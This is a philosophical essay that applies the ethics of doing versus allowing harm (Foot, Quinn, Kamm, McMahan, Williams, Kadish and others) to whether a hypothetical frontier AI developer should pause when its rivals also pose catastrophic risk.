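Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone with suitable computers to run it, can count as doing harm in some cases and not in others. Foot's standard example of killing is sending people poisoned food. The victims choose to eat it without knowing what it contains, and the sender is still the agent of their deaths. If someone runs D's released model for an ordinary purpose and it causes a catastrophe by itself, D is like the sender. If a user removes the safeguards and directs the model to kill, D is more like someone who lends a ladder to a burglar.

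Selling access is different because D runs the model on its own computers and can stop at any time. When the model itself causes the harm, D has both initiated and sustained the sequence. When a customer deliberately uses the model to cause harm, D's computers are still running it, which connects D more closely to the deaths than publishing a paper would.

### Why doing harm might be harder to justify

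Foot traces the difference to two kinds of rights. People have a right that others not interfere with them, and sometimes a right to other people's goods or services. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than withholding help. In one pair of her cases, a rescuer is driving to save five people from the tide. The rescuer may pass by someone who needs saving from a different danger, but may not drive over a person trapped on the road, even though in both cases one person would die and five would be saved.

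Quinn explains why the right against interference should be stronger, starting from the person trapped on the road. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, the rescuer would have to spare him only when he stood to lose more than others stood to gain. His own wishes would make no difference. Quinn concludes that his body would then in effect belong to the community, for use in its overall interest. It is his only if his say over what happens to it can override the greater needs of others.

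Frances Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn's argument doesn't single out rights against interference. One could divide rights into those of children and those of adults, or into rights over the upper and lower halves of the body, and give one set priority. These divisions would be arbitrary, but in her view the argument supports them as well as it supports Quinn's own.

Woollard tries to supply what is missing with the idea of imposition, an intrusion on what belongs to someone. Bob causally imposes on Victor if his behaviour reaches Victor's body through a chain of substantial facts. Victor normatively imposes on Bob if Victor's needs require Bob to use his own body or belongings for Victor. A car would hardly be mine if others could take it whenever they needed it, or if I had to lend it whenever doing so would make the world better. So for anything to belong to a person, that person needs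 some protection from both kinds of imposition. A rule against doing harm protects people from causal imposition, and a permission to allow harm protects them from normative imposition. Giving priority to the upper half of the body would not protect the lower half from either kind.

Woollard's defence protects D less than it protects the people D's system might kill. Her clearest example of a belonging is a person's body, but D is a company and has only money, computers and contracts. It therefore has a weaker complaint if morality requires it to use its resources for other people's safety. The people its system might kill do have bodies, so they keep all of their protection even though the agent is a company. Woollard does allow strong enough considerations to override that protection, but she doesn't say exactly how strong they must be.

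Frances Kamm looks instead at what the victim loses. On her view, letting die has two essential properties that can make it more acceptable than killing: the victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help, and the alternative is for someone to interfere with the agent. She holds that people have a stronger claim, relative to a particular agent, to what they have without that agent's current efforts. Kamm allows that some killings share these properties and are then morally equivalent to letting die, so whether a case is killing or letting die doesn't by itself determine how serious it is.

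Samuel Scheffler's 2004 defence of the distinction between doing and allowing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs in two parts, focuses on the agent. First, people who accept moral requirements must see themselves as able to regulate their conduct in the light of reasons. Regulating conduct is something they do, so they already take special responsibility for what they do. Second, Scheffler argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this. A morality that only required people to make the best use of every opportunity would treat their agency as a mere instrument. But whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming them would have the best results, so people who hold each other responsible already treat agency as more than an instrument. The argument applies to D if D can hold itself to rules as a single agent. It supports drawing some distinction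 between doing and allowing, but it doesn't establish which of the four tests is right or how much weight the distinction should have.

### What the bathtub cases can prove

James Rachels posed the best-known challenge to the doctrine with the cases of Smith, who drowns his young cousin, and Jones, who watches his cousin drown. Rachels generalized from them in *Killing and Starving to Death*, where he maintained that letting people die of hunger is just as bad as killing them.

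Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are equally bad, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of blame. Scott Hill doubts that the cases are otherwise alike, because Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith could not merely let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him rather than leave him to drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

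Foot accepts that Jones may be as bad as Smith. Smith violates a duty not to interfere. Jones violates a duty to help, because charity and the special duty of care owed to children both require him to save the boy. The two wrongs can be equally serious in this case, but they aren't always. Someone with five other lives to save might be excused from the duty to help but not from the duty not to kill.

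Quinn's point that the doctrine concerns justification leads to a similar result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that killing requires ten units of justification and letting die requires two. Smith and Jones have none, so both act wrongly, and comparing them can't show that the requirements differ. A person with five units may let someone die but may not kill. D is more like this person than like Smith or Jones, because a lower total risk gives D some justification for building.

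Shelly Kagan rejects the moral distinction between doing and allowing but also criticises Rachels's inference. The inference assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan traces this to the idea that an act's moral status is a sum, to which each factor adds a fixed amount, and asks why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied. Kamm likewise holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts. One could as easily find a pair of cases in which killing seems much worse than letting die. If that pair and Rachels's both supported general conclusions, killing would be both worse than letting die and no worse. Kagan's criticism therefore also limits what defenders of the doctrine can prove with a single pair, such as Foot's two rescues.

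### Objections that don't depend on matched pairs

Bennett's analysis leads to a more direct denial that the distinction matters morally. If doing harm only means that most of one's alternatives would have avoided it, the distinction depends on the number of those alternatives, which seems morally unimportant. He thinks the doctrine is appealing because harms we do are usually easy to avoid, while harms we allow are often hard to prevent. If a harm done and a harm allowed are equally hard to avoid and nothing else differs, he sees no moral difference between them. D would have to give up a lot to pause, so the usual explanation of why doing harm is worse gives it less reason to pause. But the case of Henry and the dust suggests that Bennett's distinction isn't quite the one people ordinarily draw, so the ordinary distinction might matter even if his does not.

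Kagan questions whether any analysis of the distinction between doing and allowing harm can both match our judgements and make the distinction morally important. He considers a test on which an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Suppose a prince squanders his inheritance, his elder brother the king refuses him food, and he starves. Without the elder brother, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test wrongly counts the king's refusal as a killing. Woollard's account of imposition is one attempt to meet Kagan's challenge. If Blair's objections are right, the account is better at explaining why the distinction matters than at explaining some clear cases of doing harm.

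Another doubt is about proportion. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, asks whether how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole life that would otherwise be saved. The question is much harder at D's scale, where the five-point difference in total risk means about 400 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* objects that such distinctions don't matter in the right way to the potential victims. Someone facing an AI catastrophe has an obvious reason to want the total risk as low as possible, and much less reason to care whose system causes it.

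### Five people on each track

In the usual trolley case, most people would let a bystander turn the trolley away from five people and towards one. Derek Parfit concluded from this that the direction in which a threat is heading gives no reason against redirecting it. Kamm replied with a case in which five people are on the main track and five others are on the side track. If killing and letting die were on a par, she argued, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, yet it clearly does. She concluded that if turning it towards one person is permissible, it is permissible despite the difference between killing and letting die.

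If the catastrophes on both sides are equal, D's choice has the same basic structure, and in one respect D is in a worse position than the bystander. Foot distinguishes diverting an existing threat from starting a new one. She thinks we may divert a flood to an area where it will drown fewer people, but may not start a flood to put out a fire that would kill more. D adds a system of its own rather than redirecting its rivals' systems towards other victims.

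But Kamm's two tracks have different people on them, while a catastrophe from either D's system or a rival's would kill nearly everyone. Suppose that both tracks led to the same five people. Turning the trolley would still kill them, but none could complain that they would otherwise have been safe, so it is much less clear that the bystander would wrong them. D's case lies between these two versions, because everyone is at risk whatever D does, but people killed by D's system might have survived if D had paused. Kamm's case therefore supports giving some weight to the difference between doing and allowing when the numbers are equal. It doesn't show whether that difference matters more than five percentage points of total risk.

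### How much the classification should count

A judge can treat building and deploying the system as doing harm, since all four tests classify it that way. The objections to the tests mostly concern other cases, or how to explain clear ones. Publishing research, releasing weights and selling access need to be judged separately, because a developer may do all three and the harm may depend on someone else's choice.

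How much it should matter whether building counts as doing harm depends on what the judge thinks explains the doctrine. If Bennett is right, the distinction has no weight in itself, and D should look at the total risk and at how hard each harm is to avoid. On Quinn's view, what the people at risk would agree to is decisive, because a person's right over their own body must lapse if they consent to the harm. People might accept D's system in exchange for a lower total risk, but D has no authority to accept it for them.

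On Kamm's view, whether building counts as doing harm depends largely on what people would have had without D. If D pauses, they have an 80% chance of surviving without its help, so its system mainly threatens lives they would have had anyway. If the rivals' risk after a pause were instead 99%, nearly everyone who survived when D built would owe their survival to D. A catastrophe from D's system would then mostly take lives that people had only because of D's help, so building would be closer to letting die.

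## Deciding whether pausing allows harm or removes a barrier to it

If D pauses and a rival's system then kills nearly everyone, D seems only to have allowed the catastrophe, since the rival built the system. But D may believe that its presence at the frontier protects people from more reckless competitors. If it is right, pausing is more like pulling in a rope that a drowning stranger is holding than like standing by while the stranger drowns.

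Joe Carlsmith defends something close to this belief in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He argues that a company at the frontier can do useful things that outsiders can't, that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that their expected benefits currently outweigh the harm from its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will itself cause, or help to cause, human extinction or disempowerment.

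### What the protection could consist of

In the example, building lowers the risk from D's rivals by 15 percentage points. The assumption that only one catastrophe can happen accounts for just 2 of those points. The other 13 must come from something D does to restrain its rivals or shield people from them.

A technical lead is the most obvious candidate for a barrier. Leads are short. Amodei puts the gap between American companies at no more than a few months. A lead lets D spend longer on testing without losing first place, and it may let D discover a dangerous capability early enough to warn others. It protects people only if D uses it for one of these purposes, because it doesn't stop anyone else from training a model.

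D also employs people and earns money that would otherwise go partly to its rivals. But Carlsmith warns that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Some might be making a rival safer or working for a government. He lists the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic as one reason to think the company might do more harm than good. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show where customers would go.

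Safety research is easier to identify. Carlsmith's list of useful work includes research on aligning frontier models, which the company can share as a public good, and demonstrations of alarming behaviour in its models. How much this research makes rivals safer depends on whether they use it, and he doesn't measure this. Published results would remain available during a pause, but D would gradually lose the ability to study the newest systems.

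D's models might also have defensive uses, such as finding security flaws before a rival's system exploits them. D could keep running its existing systems during a pause, so this protection would become outdated rather than vanish. Nobody knows how much this protection would help against a system capable of killing nearly everyone.

The last candidate is influence on industry norms and law. Amodei's account of a "Race to the Top" is some evidence of such influence. Carlsmith adds that a frontier company can share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, though he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do so if it would cripple its business. D might even gain influence by pausing, because a warning is easier to believe from a company that has given up revenue.

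So D has reason to think it provides some protection, but no good evidence that the protection is worth 13 points. Some of that protection would also remain if D paused, because D could still turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally and do one of these.

### Nets, respirators and trapdoors

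Philosophers discuss several cases in which someone removes a barrier to harm. In Jeff McMahan's best-known example, someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter places a self-standing net below. In one version, the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to catch two other people. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper, while the firefighter only lets the jumper die. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes his similar pair of cases about a respirator. An enemy who sneaks into the hospital and turns it off does harm, but a doctor who turns it off with official approval merely allows the patient to die.

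The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two further cases. In the first, a man who has given his accountant full power of attorney learns that, because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away 10% of his income to save people in an impoverished village. He phones to stop the payment, which looks like merely allowing the villagers to die. In the second, an innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose round his neck when somebody pulls a lever and opens the trapdoor. This looks like killing, even though the lever only removes the floor. Jonathan Schaffer points out that many guns work in much the same way, since pulling the trigger removes a part that was holding the mechanism back.

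Quinn and Bennett classify every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm results from an action. They then have to explain why stopping the payment to the village looks so much like declining to give.

Samuel Rickless, like Foot on the usual reading of her work, takes the opposite view that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm. Rickless thinks that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement about the net, and that a passer-by who moved it to save five others would merely allow the jumper's death. He treats the gallows differently because nothing was threatening the man before the lever moved, so whoever pulls it starts a harmful sequence instead of unblocking an existing one.

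Woollard tests the point about malice by giving the agent a good motive. A man takes a net from under someone jumping from a burning building because he needs it to save his wife from another fire. If the net is his, he merely allows the jumper to die, and Woollard thinks he may take it. If the net belongs to the jumper, he does harm and acts wrongly. Since his motive is the same, malice can't explain the difference. Woollard and McMahan therefore classify some removals of barriers as doing and others as allowing.

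Other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a third category. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and considers it morally equivalent to allowing harm unless the resources the victim needs belong to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and thinks it differs morally from both doing and allowing harm because so much depends on who has a right to the resource.

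In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland ask whether affluent people contribute to poverty or merely fail to relieve it, and they add a third category, enabling, to help answer the question. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, describes their account with three cases in which a cart rolls downhill and injures Bill. If Sue pushes the cart, she performs a relevant action, and a complete causal process connects it to the injury. If she fails to put a rock in the cart's way, there is no relevant action and no such process. If she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, she enables the harm, because she performs a relevant action but no complete process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland hold that people must make greater sacrifices to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater sacrifices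 still to avoid doing it.

Barry and Øverland base this ranking on the idea of giving rise to cost, which a person does when their location, movements or agency results in harm to someone. People who do or enable harm usually give rise to cost, whereas people who merely allow harm do not, and those who do harm have the most control over it. The reviewer of *Responding to Global Poverty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this idea can explain the difference between doing, enabling and allowing harm, because working out who gave rise to a cost already requires knowing who was causally involved. Woollard objects to their account of a complete causal process, which they explain in simple cases by the transfer or release of energy. She says a bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence, although energy hardly explains how. The same difficulty arises for D,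 because it influences rivals through salaries, publications and rules.

### Taking down a barrier and ceasing to maintain one

These disagreements matter less for an ordinary pause than they seem to, because D may not be removing a barrier at all. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2005) discuss Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Doctors removed his feeding tube with the permission of the British courts. Persson and Savulescu hold that removing the tube caused his death, because it changed his situation, but that the doctors would have let him die if they had instead not replaced his bag of food when it ran out.

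Most of D's protection has to be renewed, like the bags of food. D stays ahead of its rivals and keeps some of the best researchers from joining them only while it continues training models and paying staff. When D pauses, it stops supplying that protection. On Quinn's test, D's most direct contribution to a later catastrophe is an inaction. On Bennett's test, D's conduct is negatively relevant to the catastrophe, because most other ways of using its money and computers would not have restrained anyone either. So even philosophers who treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm can say that this kind of pause allows harm.

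The exception is protection that would continue unless D cancelled it, just as the payment to the village would have gone through without the phone call. If D cancels a defensive service that was set to renew automatically, Quinn and Bennett seem committed to saying that D does any harm that follows.

McMahan asks whether the person who removes a barrier also provided it, whether it needs anything more from that person, and whether it is already operating. People who remove a barrier merely allow harm if they provided the barrier and it either needs more from them or is not yet operating. Otherwise they do harm. This test classifies D's possible forms of protection as follows.

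| Protection | Did D provide it? | Does it need more from D? | Is it operating? | Effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lead | Yes | Yes, continual training | Only if D uses it to restrain rivals or warn people | Allows harm |
| Staff and customers kept from rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows harm |
| Published safety research | Yes | No | Yes, where rivals use it | Removes nothing |
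| Future safety research | Yes | Yes | No | Allows harm |
| Defensive systems on D's computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allows harm as they go out of date |
| D's example to the industry | Yes | Probably | Yes, where rivals follow it | Allows harm if rivals stop following it |
| Laws that D helped to pass | Only in part | No | Yes | Removes nothing |

Persson and Savulescu object to how McMahan decides whether a barrier needs more from its provider. He counts a life-support machine as needing more if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even when nobody has to do anything to keep it running. They suspect he calls switching it off "letting die" because the provider is entitled to do it, which would be a moral judgement in place of an analysis. McMahan's view also implies that a man who takes fish out of his own aquarium lets them die, while a man who takes fish out of the sea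 kills them. If one sea fish had slipped into the aquarium, an owner who emptied it would kill that fish and let the others die.

The objection affects the entry for defensive systems, which depends largely on D's ownership of the computers. It has less force against the entries for staff, training and future research, which require D to keep acting whoever owns the resources. Where ownership does matter, other people's claims matter too. Woollard argues that whether rich countries do something close to harm through a trade agreement depends partly on whether poor people have a claim to the barrier against poverty that the agreement removes. Similarly, if a government paid D to build a defence against rivals' systems, the public would have a claim to that defence, and withdrawing it would be closer to doing harm.

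Ownership doesn't excuse every withdrawal either. Many people would call it murder if a man pulled his own net from under someone in mid-air just to protect its expensive frame from the heat. D has a much better reason for pausing, because D's net has a 10% chance of killing everyone it is meant to catch.

### When leaving does more than withdraw help

Suppose that on its last day at the frontier, D gives a rival its model's weights and sells the rival its chips, which raises the rivals' risk from 20% to 30%. The extra 10 points come from the handover, and D could have paused without it. McMahan's leniency towards people who withdraw their own aid doesn't apply, because D is supplying a means of harm. Quinn would count the handover as doing harm, and it is at least enabling harm on the definitions used here. If D instead let its lease on the chips run out and their owner rented them to the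 rival, D would only be allowing harm.

D might also disable something that no longer depends on it. Suppose D has installed defensive software on hospitals' own computers, where it would keep working without D, and then sends an update that switches it off. D provided this barrier, but it is operating and needs nothing more from D, so on McMahan's test D does harm. Woollard would reach the same result because the software belongs to the hospitals.

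The classification can also depend on who ends the protection. If a government orders D alone to stop, it removes a barrier that it didn't provide. Leaving aside the rivals' own choices, McMahan's test counts the government as doing the resulting harm, provided the protection was real. But he allows one agent to act for another, as when a doctor disconnects a patient at the request of the person keeping the patient alive. So if D asked for the order, the order would count as D withdrawing its own protection.

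Pausing is harder to classify when it breaks a promise. Suppose D promises several governments that it will watch for dangerous behaviour by rivals' systems, so they close their own monitoring programmes. D then pauses and stops watching. Charlotte Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, lists promises among the facts that make allowing harm harder to justify but still leave it a case of allowing harm. That is enough to explain why D should have kept its word. But by making the promise, D also helped to remove the barrier those programmes provided. D resembles someone who shouts to a person at a high window to jump, promising a net, and then walks off with it. Walking off withdraws aid, but the shout caused the person to jump.

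### When D helped to start the race

The person who shouts and walks away is responsible for the jumper needing a net. A developer may likewise have created some of the danger it now holds back, for instance if its early research showed rivals how to build more capable systems. In 1993 McMahan said that withdrawing aid is letting die only if the agent did not cause the need for it, but he later dropped this condition. If someone infects a patient, keeps the patient alive by connecting their two bodies, and then disconnects them, McMahan's later view is that the infector lets the patient die by disconnecting. But the disconnection also makes it true that the infector killed the patient by infecting him.

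A poisoner who can still warn the man about to drink from her teapot is in the same position. Jason Hanna's *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015) presents such cases as a neglected puzzle for people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and offers two tests.

It seems that the poisoner must warn her one victim even if she could save five drowning strangers instead. If keeping quiet were ordinary allowing, she should save the five, because she would only be choosing whom to let die. It also seems that she must not drive over one person to warn five people she has poisoned. If keeping quiet were ordinary doing, she should drive over the one, because she would be killing one person instead of five. Her silence is therefore harder to justify than ordinary allowing and easier to justify than ordinary doing.

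Persson had already described the choice that defenders of the doctrine therefore face. They can give special importance to what an agent does now, which explains why the poisoner must not drive over anyone. Or they can give it to all of the agent's own conduct, including past conduct, which explains why she must warn her victim. They seem to need both, and Persson thinks neither is satisfactory. He finds it mysterious that the present should matter so much, and he says special concern for one's own wrongs, rather than for everyone's, has "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". He also imagines a woman who has her finger on a trigger and feels a spasm starting in it. If she doesn't suppress the spasm, she lets herself kill someone, but Persson can't see why a twitch inside her body should matter more than a natural cause outside it.

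Unruh shows that such cases are common when a long time passes between an act and the harm. A government that funds coal-fired power stations may be able to limit the damage 50 years later, and if it doesn't, it lets itself do harm. An organisation can let itself do harm only if its behaviour can affect the outcome and it is the same agent at both times. Her example is a city council that bought cheap, faulty switchboards for its railway and now declines to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could have persuaded it to replace them, but didn't, only allows the harm.

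A company can meet both conditions, but it matters which company did what. Carlsmith says that Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in accelerating AI capabilities, and mentions Amodei's work on early GPT models. Amodei did that work at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. On Unruh's criterion, OpenAI and perhaps Amodei are responsible for it, while Anthropic is responsible for what it has done since its founding. The company's work must also have made a difference. If rivals would have found D's methods a few weeks later anyway, D's early work explains little of the present danger.

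D will rarely be sure how much it contributed, but uncertainty may not excuse it. Unruh imagines a poisoner who can't remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She can either go back and pour the tea away or save five strangers who have definitely taken arsenic. Unruh's intuition is that she may go back even if she is only 75% certain that it was arsenic. But D's connection to the harm is less direct than the poisoner's, because D's rivals chose to use its methods. If D's early work only enabled the harm, by pausing D lets itself have enabled harm, which is presumably easier to justify than letting oneself have killed.

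### Undoing one's own protection

Hanna's harder case fits a developer that first sped up the race and has since restrained it. In it, an agent started something last week that would kill five people. Five minutes ago, she pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. She can now press a second button that cancels the effects of the first, so that the five die and the one lives.

Hanna thinks defenders of the doctrine would have to tell the agent to press it. They hold that she should never have started the process that will kill the one, and it would be odd to let her continue it when she could easily stop it. Unruh suggests a reason not to press it, which is that the five are out of danger now and cancelling the rescue would put them back in it. She doesn't think the doctrine itself favours either view, since the agent lets herself do harm whichever she chooses.

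If D's early work created the danger from rivals, then its present building corresponds to the first button and pausing corresponds to the second. Pausing would end the 10% risk from D's system but bring back 15 percentage points of risk from rivals. D should still pause on Hanna's reading of the doctrine. But on the view Unruh suggests, once D has started restraining a danger it created, it can't simply stop.

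Both sides of this dispute assume that the two threats put different people at risk, whereas D and its rivals threaten the same people. Persson and Savulescu describe a case with a single victim. Doctors give a dying patient a drug and then discover that he is allergic to it. If they leave the drug running, the allergic reaction will kill him, and they will have killed him by giving it. If they withdraw it, his original disease will kill him just as soon. Suppose that leaving the drug running would be slightly better for him, and that he wants it for that reason. Persson and Savulescu say that the doctors should leave it running, even though this means killing him, and they take this to count against the view that killing is always harder to justify than letting die.

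By the same reasoning, D should keep building, since a 15% risk is better for everyone than a 20% risk. But the patient wants the treatment to continue, and D has not asked the people who would bear the risk from its system. Quinn could accept the doctors' decision without giving up the doctrine, because he thinks the right against harm protects a person's say over his own body. The case therefore supports D less than it would if only the size of the risks mattered.

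### What D would owe besides stopping

A poisoner who throws away the rest of her poison has still left poisoned tea in the pot. Similarly, a pause keeps D from adding to the danger but does nothing about the danger D has already added.

Unruh thinks such cases are best understood as a special kind of allowing, which is harder to justify because of the agent's past. One explanation she offers is that we wrong people by putting them at risk, and so owe them special efforts to prevent, reduce or offset the harm. Hanna rejects this explanation. Unruh's own discussion also raises a difficulty, because she thinks the poisoner must warn her victim even if she put the poison in the pot innocently, as the only safe place to hide it from someone worse. If that is right, the duty doesn't depend on having acted wrongly, and D can't escape it by showing that its early research was reasonable at the time.

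Offsetting means little when the harm is the death of nearly everyone, since hardly anyone would be left to compensate. D's duty must therefore be mainly to prevent the harm. D could tell governments what it knows about the dangers of its methods, help them test rivals' systems, protect its weights from theft, and keep running its existing defences. It could also do the advocacy and free alignment research that Carlsmith imagines Anthropic doing after it leaves the race. Barry and Øverland's ranking of costs implies that a developer that enabled the danger must spend more on prevention than a bystander would have to.

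D may also have to preserve its ability to undo what it has done. In another of Unruh's cases, the agent knows in advance that she will face Hanna's two buttons, and she can disable the one that cancels the rescue. If she ought to undo a wrong step when she can, she ought not to make undoing it impossible. Publishing a model's weights would make undoing impossible for D, because it could never recall them. So would signing contracts that required it to keep training whatever its tests revealed.

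Hanna's test with the person on the road limits what D may do to make amends. A developer that says it must build because it helped start the race is proposing to remedy an old danger by creating a new one. The poisoner would be doing the same if she drove over someone to reach the teapot. The comparison is imperfect because the person on the road gains nothing from her errand, while the people D endangers are also the people it hopes to save. Even so, D's past gives it a reason to reduce the danger, and building is only one way to do that.

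How the other ways compare depends on how much risk they remove. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would have been 12% if D had never existed. D's past work then accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points of risk that remain after a pause. If D only stops, pausing is still riskier than building, at 20% against 15%. If D also makes efforts that remove those 8 points, the risk from pausing falls to 12%, though removing anything over 5 points would make pausing safer. In favor of pausing, D may count only the efforts that building would prevent or weaken. Safety research that D would publish in either case lowers both risks, but a warning that governments believe only because D has stopped selling the product lowers only the risk from pausing.

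## Weighing a rival's free choice

If D pauses and a catastrophe follows, people at a rival company will have chosen to train and release the system that caused it. D might say that the deaths are therefore the rival's responsibility and not its own. Whether that is true affects D's decision to pause, because if D would bear little responsibility for those deaths, it might reasonably give the 20% risk of catastrophe from pausing less weight than an equal risk from its own system.

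### Jim and George

Bernard Williams invented the two best-known cases of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). In one, Jim wanders into the square of a small South American town, where soldiers are about to kill twenty captives. Their captain explains that the captives are random inhabitants, being killed to discourage protests against the government. He offers Jim, as an honoured visitor, the privilege of killing one captive himself, and will then let the other nineteen go. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty, as he was about to do when Jim arrived. Jim has no hope of overpowering the soldiers, and the captives and the other villagers are begging him to accept.

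George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because of poor health. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. He is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

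Utilitarianism, in the form Williams discusses, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. On this view George should take the job and Jim should kill a captive, and Williams thinks a utilitarian must find both answers obvious. He traces this to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that people who are responsible for anything are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves, even when the outcome depends on somebody else's choice. If D accepted negative responsibility, it would count a rival's catastrophe the same as its own. It would then compare 15% with 20% and decide to build.

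Williams objects that the doctrine ignores Pedro's role. In a sense Jim is responsible if Pedro kills twenty people, since Jim could have prevented it. But Jim doesn't make Pedro shoot, and if Jim refused and the captain claimed to have no alternative, the captain would be lying. Jim's refusal only gives Pedro an opportunity to carry out his own projects. Williams bases his argument on this difference between one's own projects and other people's. He thinks the distinction between action and inaction also matters, but that it is too unclear to rely on much in very difficult cases.

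Williams doesn't conclude that people may ignore what others will do. Jim could hardly say that the killings were none of his business, and Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is probably right in Jim's case. He thinks it is wrong in George's. Some people build their lives around a cause, such as the abolition of chemical weapons. Williams finds it absurd to demand that such a person set the cause aside whenever other people's projects change which action would produce the most utility. He considers this demand an attack on the person's integrity.

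George looks a good deal like a developer that is considering a pause. Both could refuse to take part in dangerous work, and both have been told that less scrupulous people will then do it. But George would be taking a post that somebody is going to fill anyway, and would slow the laboratory down by filling it. D would be adding a laboratory. Its system brings a 10% risk that nobody else's system brings, and its rivals are already at work and don't need D's place. (Whether being replaceable excuses anyone is a question about how several developers share responsibility.)

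George is also obscure. Williams considers whether George's choice might set an example, but dismisses the idea because George's position isn't public enough and other chemists have probably made up their minds. A leading developer's pause would be very public, so D can't dismiss the chance, *r*, that it would lead every rival to stop as Williams dismisses George's influence, though *r* may be small.

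Integrity is harder to apply to a company. A company can adopt a mission and betray it, but it has no life built around a cause, and it is hard to say what it would mean to alienate a company from its convictions. D's employees do have such lives. If D asks an engineer to work on the system, and she believes a keener engineer will otherwise do it, her position is closer to George's than D's is.

Jim has a much stronger argument for taking part than D does. If Jim chose his victim at random, each captive's chance of being killed would fall from 100% to 5%. By building, D lowers everyone's chance only from 20% to 15%. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, while the people D puts at risk haven't asked it to build. So although Jim is probably permitted to shoot, it doesn't follow that D is permitted to build.

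### The voluntary intervention principle

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found a more definite rule about other people's choices in the criminal law. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes their formulation of it, known as the voluntary intervention principle. A second person's intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility for the harm if it meets these conditions:

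- The intervention is "free, deliberate and informed".
- The second person is not acting in concert with the first.
- The second person intends the harm or recklessly courts it.

A rival that builds its system knowing it has a 20% chance of killing nearly everyone acts recklessly. A rival that honestly believes its system is safe is not fully informed and may not be reckless, so the principle may give D no relief. The principle would also give D little relief if a government forced the rival to build. It therefore has the odd consequence that D has a better excuse for pausing if it leaves the field to reckless rivals than if it leaves it to well-meaning but mistaken ones.

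Sanford Kadish gave the principle a central place in the law of complicity, which deals with people who help others commit crimes. In *Accomplice Liability*, Capps (2020) explains Kadish's version with a theft. Alice distracts Violet while Peter, whom Alice has paid, moves Violet's wallet into Alice's purse. On Kadish's account, Alice did not commit the theft, because the causal chain from her conduct to the loss runs through Peter's voluntary act. A court can still convict her as Peter's accomplice. If Peter had programmed a drone to take the wallet, he would have committed the theft himself, because a drone does not act voluntarily.

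Capps doubts that the difference between Peter and the drone matters so much. When the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, her critics disputed the word "massacre". Capps knows of nobody who seriously argued that, if the bombings were massacres, the pilots had committed them and Truman had not.

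Kadish himself came to question the moral basis of the rule. In *Reckless Complicity* (1997), he asks why English and American law punishes people who recklessly cause a death, but usually not people who recklessly help someone else commit a crime. In his example, an employee who is ill in bed wants some records from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a man he knows is a career burglar. He is aware that the burglar may come back later and steal the contents, and the burglar does. Under the usual rule, the employee isn't an accomplice to the burglary, because he didn't intend it.

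One explanation is that people couldn't go about their ordinary business if they had to worry about every crime it might help others commit. The legal scholar Glanville Williams gave the examples of a taxi driver who suspects that his passenger is on a criminal errand and a barman whose customer may drive home drunk. Kadish agrees that mere suspicion shouldn't make anyone a criminal, but he remarks that people "aren't all that unpredictable." In his view, the law could hold helpers liable only if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, the standard it already applies to recklessly caused deaths.

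He concludes that the real explanation is an ethic of individualism, which holds that the wrongs others might commit shouldn't limit anyone's freedom to act within the law. He calls this ethic deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic". But he opposes a new crime of reckless help, because he thinks America already overuses its criminal law. D should be careful about taking moral comfort from the legal rule, because one of its main theorists doubted its moral basis and would have kept it partly for reasons unrelated to whether the helper behaved well.

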